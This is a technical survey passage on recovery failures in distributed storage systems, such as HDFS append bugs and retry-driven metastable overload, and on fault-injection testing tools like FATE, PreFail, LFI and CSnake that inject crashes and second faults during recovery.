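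Such bugs are hard to find by reading handlers line by line. Developers had to redesign a mechanism to fix 47% of the failures taken from issue trackers. Another 32% needed only a correction to the implementation, and the rest were still unresolved. In the 2014 study, by contrast, 35% of the catastrophic failures came from trivial mistakes in the handler.

Alquraan and colleagues also report that 90% of the partition failures were silent, meaning that the user's program received no warning. In the 2014 study, nearly all the catastrophic failures began with an explicit error, and 76% of all failures left a relevant error message. Yuan and colleagues looked for those messages in the systems' logs. The two findings are compatible because a system can log an error without warning the user's program.

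Only 1% of the partition failures needed two partitions, but that figure covers only second faults of the same kind, so it doesn't show that second faults rarely matter. In one failure of Hazelcast, which keeps data in memory across several machines, a partition led a backup to take over as the primary copy. A coordinator that could still reach the old primary sent the backup a command to step down, and the backup deleted its data and tried to download a fresh copy. If the old primary then failed permanently before the network healed, users lost the data. This failure needed both a partition and a crash, but it counts as a single-partition failure. The researchers also excluded any failure that a crash alone could cause.

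### Overload that outlasts its cause

The MongoDB elections stop when the network recovers, but 21% of the partition failures left lasting damage. Some systems can also remain overloaded long after the original fault has gone, which engineers call a *metastable failure*. In an abstract that Tanglao (2022) reproduces, Bronson, Charapko and colleagues draw on a decade of running very large distributed systems. They report that metastable failures can occur without any hardware failure, configuration error or software bug, and that the root cause is often a feature added to make the system more efficient or reliable.

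Retries are the simplest example. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. Each user's program waits one second for an answer and then tries again, up to three tries in all. If the server freezes for ten seconds, 6,000 first tries arrive in that time, along with 5,400 second tries and 4,800 third tries, which are fewer because they start one and two seconds later. When the server resumes, 16,200 requests are waiting.

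The server takes more than 16 seconds to clear this queue, and it processes the requests in order even though most senders have stopped waiting. A new request therefore times out long before its turn, and the user's program sends it twice more. This turns 600 new requests a second into 1,800, so the queue grows by 800 every second. Almost nobody gets an answer in time, even though the freeze is over and the server is working at full speed.

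Without retries, the freeze would have left 6,000 requests in the queue, which the server would have cleared in 15 seconds with its spare capacity of 400 a second. With retries, the queue starts to shrink only if traffic falls below about 333 new requests a second, little more than half the normal level. Otherwise someone has to switch off the retries, discard the queue or turn users away. A test with one user would not reveal the problem.

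Bronson and colleagues treat the feedback loop, not the initial disturbance, as the root cause. They reason, as quoted in Brooker (2021), that many triggers can lead to the same overload, so removing the loop is more likely to prevent the next outage. Such loops can also have sources other than retries. *Vicious Cycles in Distributed Software Systems* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2023) examines 33 real cases in which an event slowed a system down and the slowdown caused more events of the same kind.

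Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports for metastable failures and analysed 22 in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022). The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours. Retry policies helped sustain the overload in more than half of the cases, and resource-intensive error handling was among the other mechanisms. Engineers' mistakes made up about 45% of the triggers, which again shows that the initial fault can have little in common with what prolongs the outage. The researchers relied on what organisations chose to publish, and short reports may not mention a feedback loop, so 22 out of 600 is a poor estimate of how common these failures are.

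Metastable failures seem to be more common among the largest outages. According to Metadata's *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade were metastable. Outages on this scale can spread beyond the provider. Yuan and colleagues mention one at AWS in 2011 that brought down Reddit, Quora, Foursquare and about 70 other sites. The sample is small and comes from one company, but the figure is a share of severe failures, so it is easier to compare with the 92% than most of the other figures are. It is well below half, though metastable failures are only one way for recovery to go wrong, and the other 11 outages may have involved faulty handlers.

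*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, states that retries, health checks, load balancing and similar mechanisms prevent or contain the vast majority of failures in the public cloud, and that metastable failures are rare. A provider has an interest in saying so, but it also sees the successful recoveries that never appear in incident reports. The measurements from MVS and Tandem are consistent with this account.

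### How far "dominant" holds

The studies differ both in the question they can answer and in the situations they count.

| Study | Failures or bugs collected | Meaning of "severe" | Main figure | What went wrong in recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems | All or most users affected | 92% of severe failures involved a mishandled error | Handler defects, with an uncounted number of second faults |
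| Sullivan and Chillarege | Defects reported in one operating system | High impact | 36% of severe failures came from faulty recovery | Mainly handler defects |
| Gao and colleagues | 103 bugs that need a crash | Whole cluster down | 11% of the bugs were severe | Handler defects and bad backups, with a second crash in 15% |
| Alquraan and colleagues | 136 failures that need a partition | Broken guarantee or system crash | About 80% of the failures were severe | Design flaws, including harmful recovery actions |
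| Huang and colleagues | 22 metastable failures | No separate category | Retries sustained more than half | Harmful recovery actions |

Only the first two rows give the share of severe failures that came from faulty recovery, and the shares differ. Faulty recovery can fairly be called the dominant cause of the catastrophic failures in the five systems in the 2014 study, but not of the high-impact failures in MVS. In both studies, it makes up a larger share of severe failures than of failures in general. The other three teams chose their cases because a crash, a partition or a feedback loop was involved, so their results can't be used to confirm or refute the 92%.

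There is much less evidence about second faults. Among these studies, only Gao and colleagues counted faults that occurred during recovery, and their 15 cases out of 103 are bugs that someone had already found and understood. If developers rarely tested for a second crash, they would have found few such bugs, so the true share could be higher. But second crashes during recovery may also be so rare in practice that these bugs cause few outages.

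## How do testing tools inject a second fault during recovery?

Testers have trouble timing a second fault to strike during recovery, because recovery is often short. Suppose the ledger program spends two seconds of a one-hour test on its retry. A disk failure at a random moment has a 1 in 1,800 chance of occurring in those two seconds, and the tester first needs another fault to make the program retry. Joshi, Gunawi and Sen note in *PREFAIL* that developers at Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Amazon nevertheless injected faults at random. Random injection is fairly simple to build, but it can easily miss rare combinations of faults.

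FATE and PreFail, two related tools from 2011, systematically search combinations of faults. Both find the recovery path by monitoring what the program does after a fault, so the tester doesn't need to locate it in advance.

### How FATE picks the moment

FATE injects faults only where a program reads from or writes to a disk, or exchanges a message with another machine. Gunawi and colleagues call these places I/O (input/output) points. They chose them because a hardware fault appears to the program as a failed I/O operation, and because a machine uses I/O operations to change the data on its disk or the information other machines have.

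FATE intercepts the operations with a thin layer of code between the program and Java's standard library. AspectJ, a tool for adding code to existing Java programs, inserts this layer automatically. The researchers still had to change the tested systems, but by fewer than 100 lines, mainly to control background jobs during a test.

When the program is about to perform an I/O operation, the layer holds the call and records a description of it. In one of the paper's examples, machine 2 is about to send machine 1 a message confirming that it is ready to receive data. The layer records the function, the source file and line, the chain of function calls that led there, both machines and the type of message. FATE combines this description with a fault that could happen at that point, such as a crash, and computes a number from the two called the *failure ID*, which is 2849067135 in this example.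 A lost connection at the same point would get a different ID. FATE can also inject permanent disk faults, corrupted data, temporary faults, and partitions that cut off a single machine or a whole rack.

The description has to be detailed because the same line of code may run on the first or last machine in a chain and may write users' data or a checksum, and HDFS may recover differently in each case. Developers supply the code that turns raw bytes into a label such as "ready to receive". Without that code, FATE still runs but cannot distinguish between different messages sent from the same place.

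A separate program, the *failure server*, records which combinations of IDs it has already used. The intercepting layer sends it each description and waits for a decision. To inject a disk or network fault, the layer throws an I/O exception. To inject a crash, FATE kills a process, since each "machine" in these tests was a process on one computer. Some faults persist, so once the server has selected a partition, the layer blocks later messages across it without contacting the server again.

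The tester chooses a task, such as writing a file, and a maximum number of faults per run. FATE then repeats the task until the server has no new combination to try. The slides for Gunawi, Joshi and colleagues' conference talk illustrate this with three failure IDs, A, B and C. With one fault per run, FATE injects A, then lets A pass and injects B, then lets both pass and injects C. With two faults per run, it tries AB, AC and BC.

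FATE can inject the second fault during recovery without anyone having to time it. After FATE injects fault A, HDFS begins to recover, and its recovery code also reads files and sends messages. Each of these operations goes through the intercepting layer, so the server can make any of them fail, including operations that never occur in a normal run.

By default, FATE tries every combination it observes, which the researchers call brute force. It ran more than 40,000 combinations of one, two or three faults in 80 hours, or about seven seconds each, and this covered only a handful of tasks. *Towards Automatically Checking Thousands of Failures with Micro-specifications*, an earlier workshop paper by Gunawi, Do and colleagues, reports that 394 failure IDs led to 41,332 combinations, and 22,872 of the runs were unsuccessful. A person then has to work out why those runs failed. Many fail because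 of the same bug, so brute force wastes both computing time and the tester's time.

### Which pairs are worth running

Gunawi and colleagues divide pairs of faults into two types. In a *dependent pair*, the program reaches the second point only if FATE has injected a fault at the first. In an *independent pair*, the program reaches the second point either way. Whether FATE then injects a fault at the second point doesn't affect the pair's type.

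The paper illustrates dependent pairs with four possible first faults, A to D, and two points, E and F, that appear only during recovery. FATE first runs the task once with each fault alone and records the points that follow.

| Fault injected | Recovery points seen afterwards | Pairs under brute force | Pairs after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | E | AE | AE |
| B | E | BE | none |
| C | E, F | CE, CF | CE, CF |
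| D | E, F | DE, DF | none |

A and B lead to the same recovery, as far as FATE can detect, and so do C and D. FATE therefore keeps one fault from each group, a method the researchers call *recovery-behaviour clustering*. Here it keeps A and C, which reduces the six pairs to three: AE, CE and CF. It still tests E twice because E occurs in two different recoveries, and a system that survives a fault at E in one may not survive it in the other.

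Two faults may differ only in the cleanup they leave for background jobs, so FATE keeps recording until HDFS reaches a *stable state*. FATE restarts dead machines, removes temporary faults such as partitions, and makes every data node report its blocks to the name node. It then waits until the name node has no more jobs for any data node. Other systems would need their own definition of a stable state.

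Independent pairs are common because several machines often run the same code at the same time. Suppose each of three machines has two I/O points, and FATE injects faults on two of the machines. There are 2 × 2 ways to choose the points and 3 × 2 ways to choose the machines in order, which makes 24 combinations. In general, *p* points on each of *N* machines give *p*² × *N*(*N* − 1) combinations.

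FATE reduces both parts of this product. It treats machines that run the same code as interchangeable, so it tries each combination of points on only one pair of machines, which removes the factor *N*(*N* − 1). It then groups the points by the recovery they cause, as it does for dependent pairs. In practice, grouping reduced 15 points to eight. On three machines, brute force would test 1,350 combinations of 15 points. Using only one pair of machines would reduce that to 225, and grouping the points would reduce it further to 64.

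Treating machines as interchangeable can miss bugs. FATE includes the machine in each failure ID because recovery may differ between the first and last machines in a chain. If FATE injected faults only on the other two machines, it could miss a bug that appears only when the last one fails. Grouping faults can also miss bugs. Faults A and B may lead to the same sequence of I/O operations but leave different contents on disk or in memory, so that a crash at E is harmless after A but loses data after B. The slides by Gunawi and colleagues list the lack of such state in failure IDs as a limitation.

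### What the shortcuts saved

Gunawi and colleagues checked whether the shortcuts missed anything by comparing them with brute force on two HDFS tasks, writing a new file and appending to an existing one. Even for these two tasks, they had to inject only crashes, and only at disk operations on data nodes, so that brute force would finish and they could debug the results.

| Task | Faults per run | Runs, brute force | Runs, pruned | Failed runs, brute force | Failed runs, pruned | Distinct bugs, both methods |
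|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append | 2 | 1,199 | 112 | 116 | 17 | 3 |
| Append | 3 | 7,720 | 618 | 3,693 | 72 | 3 |
| Write | 2 | 524 | 49 | 120 | 27 | 2 |
| Write | 3 | 3,221 | 333 | 911 | 82 | 2 |

Injecting two faults during an append gave 1,199 combinations of 45 failure IDs, which took more than two hours to run. Pruning cut the combinations to 112 and the failed runs from 116 to 17, and those 17 still led to the same three bugs. Someone who has to diagnose each failed run will value having fewer of them as much as the shorter running time. Across all four rows of the table, pruning cut testing time from 26 hours to two and a half.

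That comparison covers five bugs at most, since the three-fault runs found the same ones as the two-fault runs. If pruning had a 20% chance of missing each bug, it would still find all five about a third of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their method is "not sound", meaning they cannot prove it misses nothing, and they advise developers who have the time to fall back on brute force. The comparison is good evidence that pruning usually finds the same bugs sooner, but weak evidence about how often it misses one, especially for disk corruption and partitions, which were not tested in the comparison.

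### PreFail lets the tester write the shortcuts

FATE's shortcuts are part of the tool. In PreFail, the tester can write them as short rules called policies, and change them to suit the system or the time available. PreFail builds up sequences of faults one at a time:

1. It runs the task without any fault and records every point where it could inject one.
2. It runs the task again with a single fault at one of those points, and records the points the program reaches afterwards.
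3. It extends the sequence by adding a fault at one of these later points.
4. It applies the tester's policies to drop sequences that are not worth running.
5. It runs the remaining sequences, records what follows, and extends them again until they contain the maximum number of faults.

PreFail also uses the record of the fault-free run to identify the recovery path. For a particular fault, the recovery path is the set of points that the program reaches when PreFail injects that fault but does not reach in the fault-free run.

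One version of the ledger program checks the remote folder when no confirmation arrives. Normally, it sends the ledger, receives the confirmation and deletes the local copy. If the tester suppresses the confirmation, the program sends the ledger, tries to receive the confirmation, lists the remote folder, finds the ledger there and deletes the local copy. Removing the steps that also occur in the normal run leaves only the listing of the remote folder. A second fault during recovery is therefore a fault in that listing, which can occur only after the confirmation has failed to arrive.

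The result of the subtraction depends on how the tool identifies each point. If the ledger program sends the file again from the same line of code, a tool that identifies points by line alone will treat both uploads as the same point and subtract the retry, which is the most important part of the recovery path. Recording the chain of function calls may distinguish the two uploads, but not if the retry is a simple loop, which produces the same chain both times. The definition also ignores steps that the fault removes, so a handler that only skips an essential backup has an empty recovery path.

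PreFail has two kinds of policy. A *filter policy* determines whether to keep a given sequence of faults. For example, it might keep only sequences of crashes, or only sequences whose second fault lies on the recovery path of the first. A *cluster policy* determines whether two sequences are equivalent, and PreFail then runs one sequence from each equivalent group. FATE's grouping of dependent pairs can be expressed as a cluster policy under which two pairs are equivalent if they end with the same fault and their first faults have the same recovery path. AE would be equivalent to BE, CE to DE, and CF to DF, which again leaves three runs.

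A tool can skip some tests without relying on the tester's judgement. Joshi and colleagues inject crashes only before operations that write something. A read changes nothing on the disk or on other machines, so a crash just before a read should leave the same state as a crash just after it. Optimisations like this made testing five times more efficient on average, with a range of 1 to 21 times depending on the task and the type of fault.

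Policies save much more but can also discard useful tests. Joshi and colleagues suggest coarse policies during development, finer ones for nightly tests, and the most thorough before a major release. With various policies, they needed between a tenth and a thousandth as many runs as brute force and "still found important recovery bugs", though not necessarily all of them. When they chose suitable policies for HDFS, Cassandra and ZooKeeper, PreFail found every bug that exhaustive testing did, 10 to 200 times faster. But someone testing a new system has no exhaustive results to compare against, so they can't be sure that a policy is suitable.

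This difficulty grows with the number of combinations. Peter Alvaro, who had worked on FATE, later helped Netflix test how its services handle faults. In *monkeys in lab coats*, Alvaro and Andrus describe a case with about 100 services. If each service either works or fails, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. They advise testers to "work backwards from what you know", and they found six critical bugs in 200 experiments. That is an impressive result for so few experiments, but there are too many remaining combinations to test, so nobody can count the bugs they missed.

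### How DESTINI judges a recovery

FATE decides what goes wrong and leaves it to DESTINI, its companion tool, to decide whether the system coped. DESTINI is the test oracle. Its rules are written in the style of Datalog, a language for stating logical relations between tables of facts. In simplified form, the main rule for writing a block to HDFS is:

`error(B, N) :- complete(B), expected(B, N), not actual(B, N)`

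It means there is an error if the client has marked block B as complete but machine N, which should hold a valid copy of B, does not. DESTINI fills in both tables by watching the same kinds of disk and network operations that FATE intercepts. When the name node gives the client three machines for a block, DESTINI adds all three to the table of expected copies. When a machine creates or renames the right files, with the block's latest version number, DESTINI adds that machine to the table of actual copies.

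An injected fault changes what the system should do. If machine 3 crashes while data is flowing, HDFS should finish the write on machines 1 and 2, so DESTINI removes machine 3 from the expected copies. If machine 3 crashes earlier, while the client is still setting up the chain, the client should request a new chain, perhaps machines 1, 2 and 4. The expected behavior therefore depends on the stage at which the crash occurs. FATE reports the crash, and DESTINI infers the stage from the messages. Once all three machines have confirmed they are ready, the data-transfer stage has begun.

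This rule caught the HDFS bug described earlier, in which a client drops the healthy second machine after the third has crashed, but it did not reveal the cause. Gunawi and colleagues added two more rules, which report an error if the client is told that a live machine has failed or if one live machine loses its connection to another. These rules reported errors earlier in the run than the first rule had. They showed that when machine 2 lost its connection to machine 3, it also wrongly closed its connection to machine 1, which made machine 2 look dead.

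DESTINI also has to avoid false alarms while a recovery is unfinished. HDFS is supposed to spread the copies of a block over at least two racks, so that the block stays available if one rack is lost. If a network partition lets the client reach only one rack, HDFS may temporarily put every copy there. DESTINI therefore checks when the write completes, and again at the stable state, after FATE has removed the partition. In one test, HDFS passed the first check because the other rack was still unreachable, but failed the second because it never moved a copy to that rack. The background process that maintains the copies checked how many there were, but not which racks they were on.

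Some recoveries need a different expectation at every step. The HDFS name node lists users' files in an image and a log of recent changes, which it merges when it restarts. It creates an empty new log, writes the combined list to a new image, and then renames the new files to replace the old ones. Gunawi and colleagues crashed the name node at each step, and at first they checked only that every user file was still listed somewhere in these four files. This loose check detected that a file had disappeared, but the researchers needed a couple of hours to find out why.

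They then replaced it with rules for each step. Until the new log takes over, *f*1 and *f*2 should be in the old image and old log. Between that step and the last one, both should be in the new image. With these stricter rules, they traced the error to a moment just before the new log took over, when HDFS emptied the old log too soon. If the name node crashed at that moment, the next restart began the merge again with an empty log, and *f*2 was lost. This crash is a second fault during recovery if the merge follows an earlier crash, but if the merge follows a planned restart, a single crash is enough to lose *f*2.

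The researchers wrote 74 DESTINI checks at about five lines each, compared with between 12 and 53 lines per check in four earlier tools. Developers are likely to write more checks when each one is short. Most of the work was understanding HDFS well enough to know what to expect, and writing the code that translates raw disk and network traffic into events. The slides by Gunawi and colleagues include the objection that a formal specification "may be overkill for a protocol we plan to deprecate imminently".

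The researchers also found it easier to trigger old bugs than to detect them. FATE recreated the conditions of all 74 past HDFS recovery problems they selected, but they had written checks for only 46. Cassandra, for example, could report that it had stored a value on every machine that should hold it when only one had finished, and FATE alone would have recorded that run as successful.

### A block that nobody can reach

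One of the bugs that needed two faults affected appends to a file in HDFS. With three copies of the block, HDFS should have survived the loss of any two machines. Gunawi and colleagues found a sequence of two crashes after which the third copy was unusable, even though it was intact and its machine was still running.

The client sends new data to machine 1, which writes it to its own copy and passes it on to machine 2, which passes it on to machine 3. The sequence then runs as follows:

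1. Machine 2 crashes. Machine 1 reports the problem to the client but doesn't stop the thread that is writing the new data.
2. Before the client can continue, machines 1 and 3 have to agree on the length of the block. Each is supposed to stop writing, check that the length it remembers matches the length on its disk, and report it. Both then adopt the shorter length.
3. Machine 1 has written data to its disk but may not have updated the length in its memory. The two numbers differ, so the check throws an exception.
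4. HDFS leaves machine 1 out and continues with machine 3 alone.
5. Machine 3 crashes. No machines remain in the chain, so the append fails.

The first crash made HDFS reject Machine 1 even though it was healthy, and the second removed the only machine HDFS still accepted. Machine 1 was still running and still held the block, but HDFS couldn't access the block even after FATE ran all the background repairs.

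The background repairs should have helped. HDFS allows only one client at a time to write to a file, and that client holds a lease it has to renew. According to Cloudera, if the client dies, HDFS lets the lease expire and closes the file on the client's behalf, after making sure that all copies of the last block have the same length. According to a ticket in Apache's issue tracker, this repair has to interrupt anyone still writing to the block, because otherwise an old writer could save more data that the repair would then cut off. These precautions are reasonable, but several mechanisms now depend on the same lengths, and a wrong number in one machine's memory can make them all fail.

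Do's *TruncateBlock does not update in-memory information correctly* reports a closely related bug, in which the repair itself can produce the wrong number. Data travels from machine 3 to machine 2 to machine 1, and every copy starts at 512 bytes. Machine 3 writes the new data, so its copy grows to 1,024 bytes. Machine 2 crashes before passing anything on, so machine 1 still has 512.

Machine 1 coordinates the repair and chooses the shorter length. Machine 3 cuts its file back to 512 bytes but still has the length as 1,024 in memory, which causes no visible error at first. Machine 1 then crashes while updating its own copy. The client tries machine 1 six times, then switches to machine 3, which throws an exception because the length in its memory doesn't match the length on its disk. After five more attempts, the client treats all the machines as bad. HDFS's attempt to recover the lease fails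 with the same exception.

In this version, the handler's mistake does no harm until a second crash makes another repair necessary and that repair reads the wrong number. Do suggests updating the length in memory when the file shrinks, but isn't sure whether the change would affect other tasks. His caution seems reasonable, given how many fixes for crash bugs turned out to be incomplete.

The same tool found an append bug in HDFS that made all three copies of a block unusable, each for a different reason. As Do and Gunawi describe it, after the crashed machines restart, one copy lacks its checksum file, another fails its checksum test, and the third has a newer version number than the name node expects. A test that only counted machines holding some version of the block would find three and miss the bug, so DESTINI's table of actual copies includes only valid ones.

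### Orders of events that FATE cannot choose

FATE controls which operations fail but not the order in which they happen. If two messages are on their way to the same machine, FATE tests whatever order they arrive in on that run. It can't force the opposite order, which may expose a bug. The append bugs depend on this kind of timing, since the block became trapped only if machine 1 had written to its disk but not yet updated its memory.

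Do and Gunawi's *UpdateBlock fails due to unmatched file length* describes another append bug, in which one machine's record lists a block as 16 bytes long but the file on disk has 32. They call the bug non-deterministic because it depends on how threads on the data nodes interleave. FATE found it, but injecting the same faults again may produce a successful run, so one clean run is poor evidence that a combination of faults is safe. The pruning can also go wrong, because FATE groups faults by the recovery it observed, and a different order of events might have produced a different recovery.

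Gunawi and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from model checkers, which systematically explore the states a program can reach and, in some cases, the orders in which messages can arrive. These techniques would help test different orders of events but would multiply the number of runs again. If each of the 112 pruned append tests had only ten relevant orders, there would be 1,120 runs, almost as many as brute force needed without varying the order.

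## Is a second fault needed to find faulty recovery code?

A single fault is enough to expose most of the faulty recovery code that researchers have found, if the fault occurs at the right point and someone checks the right result. But some defects do harm only after a second fault. Researchers disagree about whether injecting faults into a running system is a good way to find either kind.

### Bugs that needed more than one fault

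Gunawi and colleagues tested HDFS with FATE for over eight months and reported 16 new bugs, all of which the developers confirmed. Five needed more than one fault, so the other 11 presumably needed only one. With so few bugs, the 95% interval for the share that needed several faults runs from about 14% to 56%. The share also reflects what the team was looking for, since they built FATE to explore combinations of faults. HDFS's developers had already fixed some of the easier recovery bugs, so the share might well be smaller in a younger system.

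A third fault added little. In the comparison of HDFS writes and appends described earlier, allowing three faults per run instead of two meant about six times as many runs and revealed no new bugs. But that comparison covered only crashes. Elsewhere, the team found a bug that needs three different faults in a row. The HDFS name node keeps its list of users' files on three disks, and the list can be lost as follows:

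1. One disk returns a temporary write error. The name node stops using that disk, so its copy of the list is soon out of date.
2. After several more updates, the name node crashes.
3. When it restarts, the name node loads the list from the disk with the latest update time. No checksum protects the file that holds this time. If corruption makes the out-of-date disk look like the newest, the name node loads the old list and copies it over the other two.

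All the recent updates are then lost. The sequence does harm only if all three faults occur. Gunawi and colleagues accept that this sounds rare, but note that a similar corruption has happened in practice.

### Why developers reported so few

Gunawi and colleagues also went through more than 1,300 HDFS issues from April 2006 to July 2010 and found 91 serious recovery problems that involved hardware faults. Leaving aside the team's own five submissions, developers had reported only three that involved multiple faults, or about 3% (interval 1% to 9%).

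Second faults during recovery may simply be rare. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 machines, each machine crashes twice a year at random, and each recovery takes ten minutes. Another machine will crash during a recovery about 76 times a year. But if each recovery depends on two particular machines, one of those two will crash during the recovery about once in six or seven years. A company with 100 such clusters would still see this about 15 times a year, and more often if machines share a power supply and tend to crash together.

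Some cases may also go unreported, because an engineer who finds two dead machines and a missing block may conclude that the system lost more machines than it could tolerate, and never look for a bug.

The third explanation is that few people tested for multiple faults, and some evidence supports it. The developers' three reports came mostly from live deployments, not from systematic tests. Gunawi and colleagues then found five such bugs in eight months, more than the developers had reported in four years. They also cite Google's engineers, who found further problems in Chubby, a lock service used by other Google systems, when they injected multiple faults at random. Gao and colleagues' later study of four other systems also fits this explanation, since 15% of the crash bugs in it involved a second crash.

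The small count is therefore weak evidence that multiple-fault bugs are rare in the code. It may still be a fair measure of how rarely they harm users, because nobody knows whether the five bugs FATE found would ever have caused an outage.

### One fault can reveal a defect that needs two to do harm

A stricter test oracle can find faulty recovery code without a second fault. Do's append bug, described earlier, causes a visible error only after a second crash, but the length in machine 3's memory is already wrong after the first crash and repair. A test that compared that length with the length on disk would find the bug at that point.

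A tester can also skip the earlier faults by setting up the state they would leave behind. For example, a tester could start the name node with one out-of-date disk and a wrong update time, without injecting a disk error or a crash.

Both shortcuts require the tester to suspect the problem, either by knowing that the two lengths should match or by wondering what happens if the update time is wrong. Injecting a second crash requires less insight, because the append fails and even a crude oracle can detect that. Probably the best practical reason to inject a second fault is that it can turn hidden damage into a detectable failure without anyone having to predict it.

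### Starting from the handler or from the running system

Yuan and colleagues describe FATE and LFI, another fault injection tool, as "top-down", meaning that the tester starts the whole system, gives it some work and injects errors as it runs. They argue that this will miss many of the remaining bugs, because a rare sequence of events often has to put the system into a rare state before an injected error can do serious damage. There are too many possible sequences to try them all, and some of these states arise only after a system has been running for a long time.

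Yuan and colleagues recommend working "bottom-up", from the error handler back to a test that reaches it. One way to automate this is *symbolic execution*, which runs a program with unknowns in place of actual inputs and records the condition for taking each branch. A solver then looks for inputs that satisfy every condition on the way to the handler. Yuan and colleagues suggest extending existing tools to do this, but they did not build such a tool. The only part of their advice they tested was static checking for the simplest mistakes, using their tool Aspirator.

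The design of their study also favours the bottom-up approach. Hadoop's developers already had a fault injection framework, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the failures in their sample are probably the ones it missed. Any method looks weak if we judge it only by the bugs it missed. Unit tests and static checkers had missed the same failures. Yuan and colleagues also say that injection tools have greatly improved reliability.

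A bottom-up test often injects an error too. For the HBase failure that took down a whole cluster, the simplest test makes the ZooKeeper call throw a KeeperException. The two sides disagree only about how to choose that call.

The case for injecting faults into a running system is strongest for bugs that arise between components. In the append bug that left a block trapped, machine 1 correctly threw an exception when the two lengths differed, so a test of that check alone would pass. The failure came from a writing thread that was still running, an exclusion that looked reasonable at the time, and a second crash.

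Some bugs may not involve an error handler. Gunawi and colleagues reproduced one in ZooKeeper, in which three machines elect a leader. If the machine with the highest number crashes at a particular point, the other two keep nominating it round after round, and the cluster never becomes available. One crash is enough to trigger the bug, but the flaw is in the election rules, so a tester who checked each exception handler could easily miss it.

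Testing handlers first still makes sense, because it takes little effort and would probably have caught more than half of the catastrophic failures in the 2014 study. Fault injection may find some of the remaining complex bugs, but nobody has rerun those failures with FATE to see how many it would find.

### LFI looks for unchecked errors

Tools that inject only one fault at a time can find many recovery bugs if they choose the fault well. *An Extensible Technique for High-Precision Testing of Recovery Code*, by Marinescu, Banabic and Candea, describes how LFI does this. Programs rely on shared libraries for jobs such as opening files and reserving memory. LFI intercepts calls to these libraries and can return an error instead of carrying them out.

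LFI first identifies which error codes each library function can return. It then examines the instructions after each call, typically about 100, to see whether the program checks for those codes. It targets the calls with missing checks. LFI therefore starts from the code, much as Yuan and colleagues recommend, but the tester must still supply a task that makes the program reach the call.

LFI found 11 new bugs in four programs. Most were missing error checks, but two were defects in recovery code, and one failed call was enough to expose each. In BIND, which translates internet names into addresses, a failed request for memory during start-up triggers a cleanup routine. The routine first checks that start-up has finished, and because it hasn't, BIND aborts. In the database MySQL, a failure to close a file triggers a cleanup that releases a lock. If the program has already released that lock,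 MySQL crashes.

MySQL checks most errors, so the researchers started by injecting faults into it at random. In 1,000 tests, they got 35 crashes, which they traced to two bugs. They then used the lock bug to measure how much the choice of fault matters, running the same MySQL test 100 times with each of three rules for choosing the fault.

| Where LFI injected a failure to close a file | Runs that triggered the bug |
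|---|---|
| At random, with a 10% chance at each attempt | 16 of 100 |
| At random, but only in the source file that contains the bug | 45 of 100 |
| Just after the program released a lock | 100 of 100 |

These figures show how much a tester gains by choosing the right moment to inject a fault, without adding a second type of fault. They don't show how likely LFI is to find an unknown bug, because the researchers wrote the last rule after they had understood this one.

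### Lineage-driven injection adds faults only where they could matter

Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein proposed *lineage-driven fault injection* in 2015. It starts from a successful run, traces what the success depended on, and "chooses only those failures that could have affected a known good outcome" (quoted in *Improving automated fault injection*).

Suppose the storage company keeps the accounting firm's ledger on servers A and B. Losing either server should leave a good copy on the other, so the tool skips single faults and makes both servers fail. If the company then restores the ledger from server C, the tool adds C to its list of things success can depend on, and then makes all three fail. It continues until the ledger is lost or it reaches a limit on the number of faults.

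The tool therefore adds a second fault only where a backup would hide the effect of the first. In this simple form, the method assumes that B's copy stays intact when A fails. If a faulty repair damaged B after A failed, the tool would miss the bug because it skips the test where only A fails.

Alvaro argues that random injection wastes effort on uninteresting faults, while injection guided by programmers is only as good as their intuition. Handwritten tests of error handlers are also limited by intuition. *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, by Alvaro and Tymon, concludes that ordinary users need tools that select the faults for them. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015), a review of the original paper, compares that paper's method with SAMC, a model checker that can also inject faults, and calls SAMC's approach a form of brute force guided by heuristics.

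Netflix's results are promising, but sources disagree on how many critical bugs were found. The slides cited earlier report six from 200 experiments, while *monkeys in lab coats ii*, by Alvaro and Andrus, reports 11 from the same number. The yield is therefore either 3% or 5.5%.

### CrashTuner looks for records that a crash makes wrong

*CrashTuner* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) crashes a machine when the program reads or writes one of the system's records about itself, such as which server holds a region. A crash can make such a record wrong. For example, if HBase's master has just read that server B holds a region and B then crashes, the master may send work to a dead machine.

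*SOSP19 Day 1, Debugging session* (2019), a set of conference notes, reports that CrashTuner removes 99.91% of the crash points that earlier methods would have tried. It found 21 new bugs, ten of them critical. The note-taker wondered how often CrashTuner's rules pick the wrong records or miss important ones. Even so, finding 21 bugs with so few crash points suggests that timing a crash well can matter more than adding another crash.

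### Retries and feedback loops

The tool from Stoica and colleagues' 2024 study of retry bugs can expose a program that retries forever, but only if the same operation keeps failing. One lasting fault can cause all of those failures, so a second fault isn't needed. As noted earlier, the tool would hide duplicated work, and so would LFI when it returns an error instead of making the call.

A retry can also cause an overload that leads to more retries. Such feedback loops often need several unusual conditions at once, and a system's own tests rarely combine them. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) presents a tool that instead looks for one link of the loop at a time. It runs an existing test with and without an injected fault and records what else goes wrong only when the fault is present. If fault A leads to fault B in one test and B leads to A in another, the tool joins the two links into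 a possible loop.

CSnake found one loop in HBase by combining three tests:

1. In a test that creates and copies many tables, CSnake slowed down the code that assigns regions to servers. Some assignments failed with an exception.
2. In a test with three servers, CSnake injected that exception. HBase excluded the server concerned, and the load balancer, which needs at least three, could no longer place regions.
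3. In a test of the load balancer, CSnake made it report this same problem. HBase retried the assignments, which gave the code from the first test more work to do.

Together, these links describe a cluster in which overload causes failed assignments, and endless retries add to the overload. No single HBase test met all the conditions for this. Two tests may have conditions that contradict each other, so before joining them CSnake does an approximate check by comparing the code that ran around the shared fault.

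Qian and colleagues report 15 new loops across HBase, Flink, OZone and two versions of HDFS. Developers have confirmed five and fixed two. Qian and colleagues also tried a simpler method, injecting one fault and watching whether it eventually led to the same fault again, but it missed 11 of the 15.

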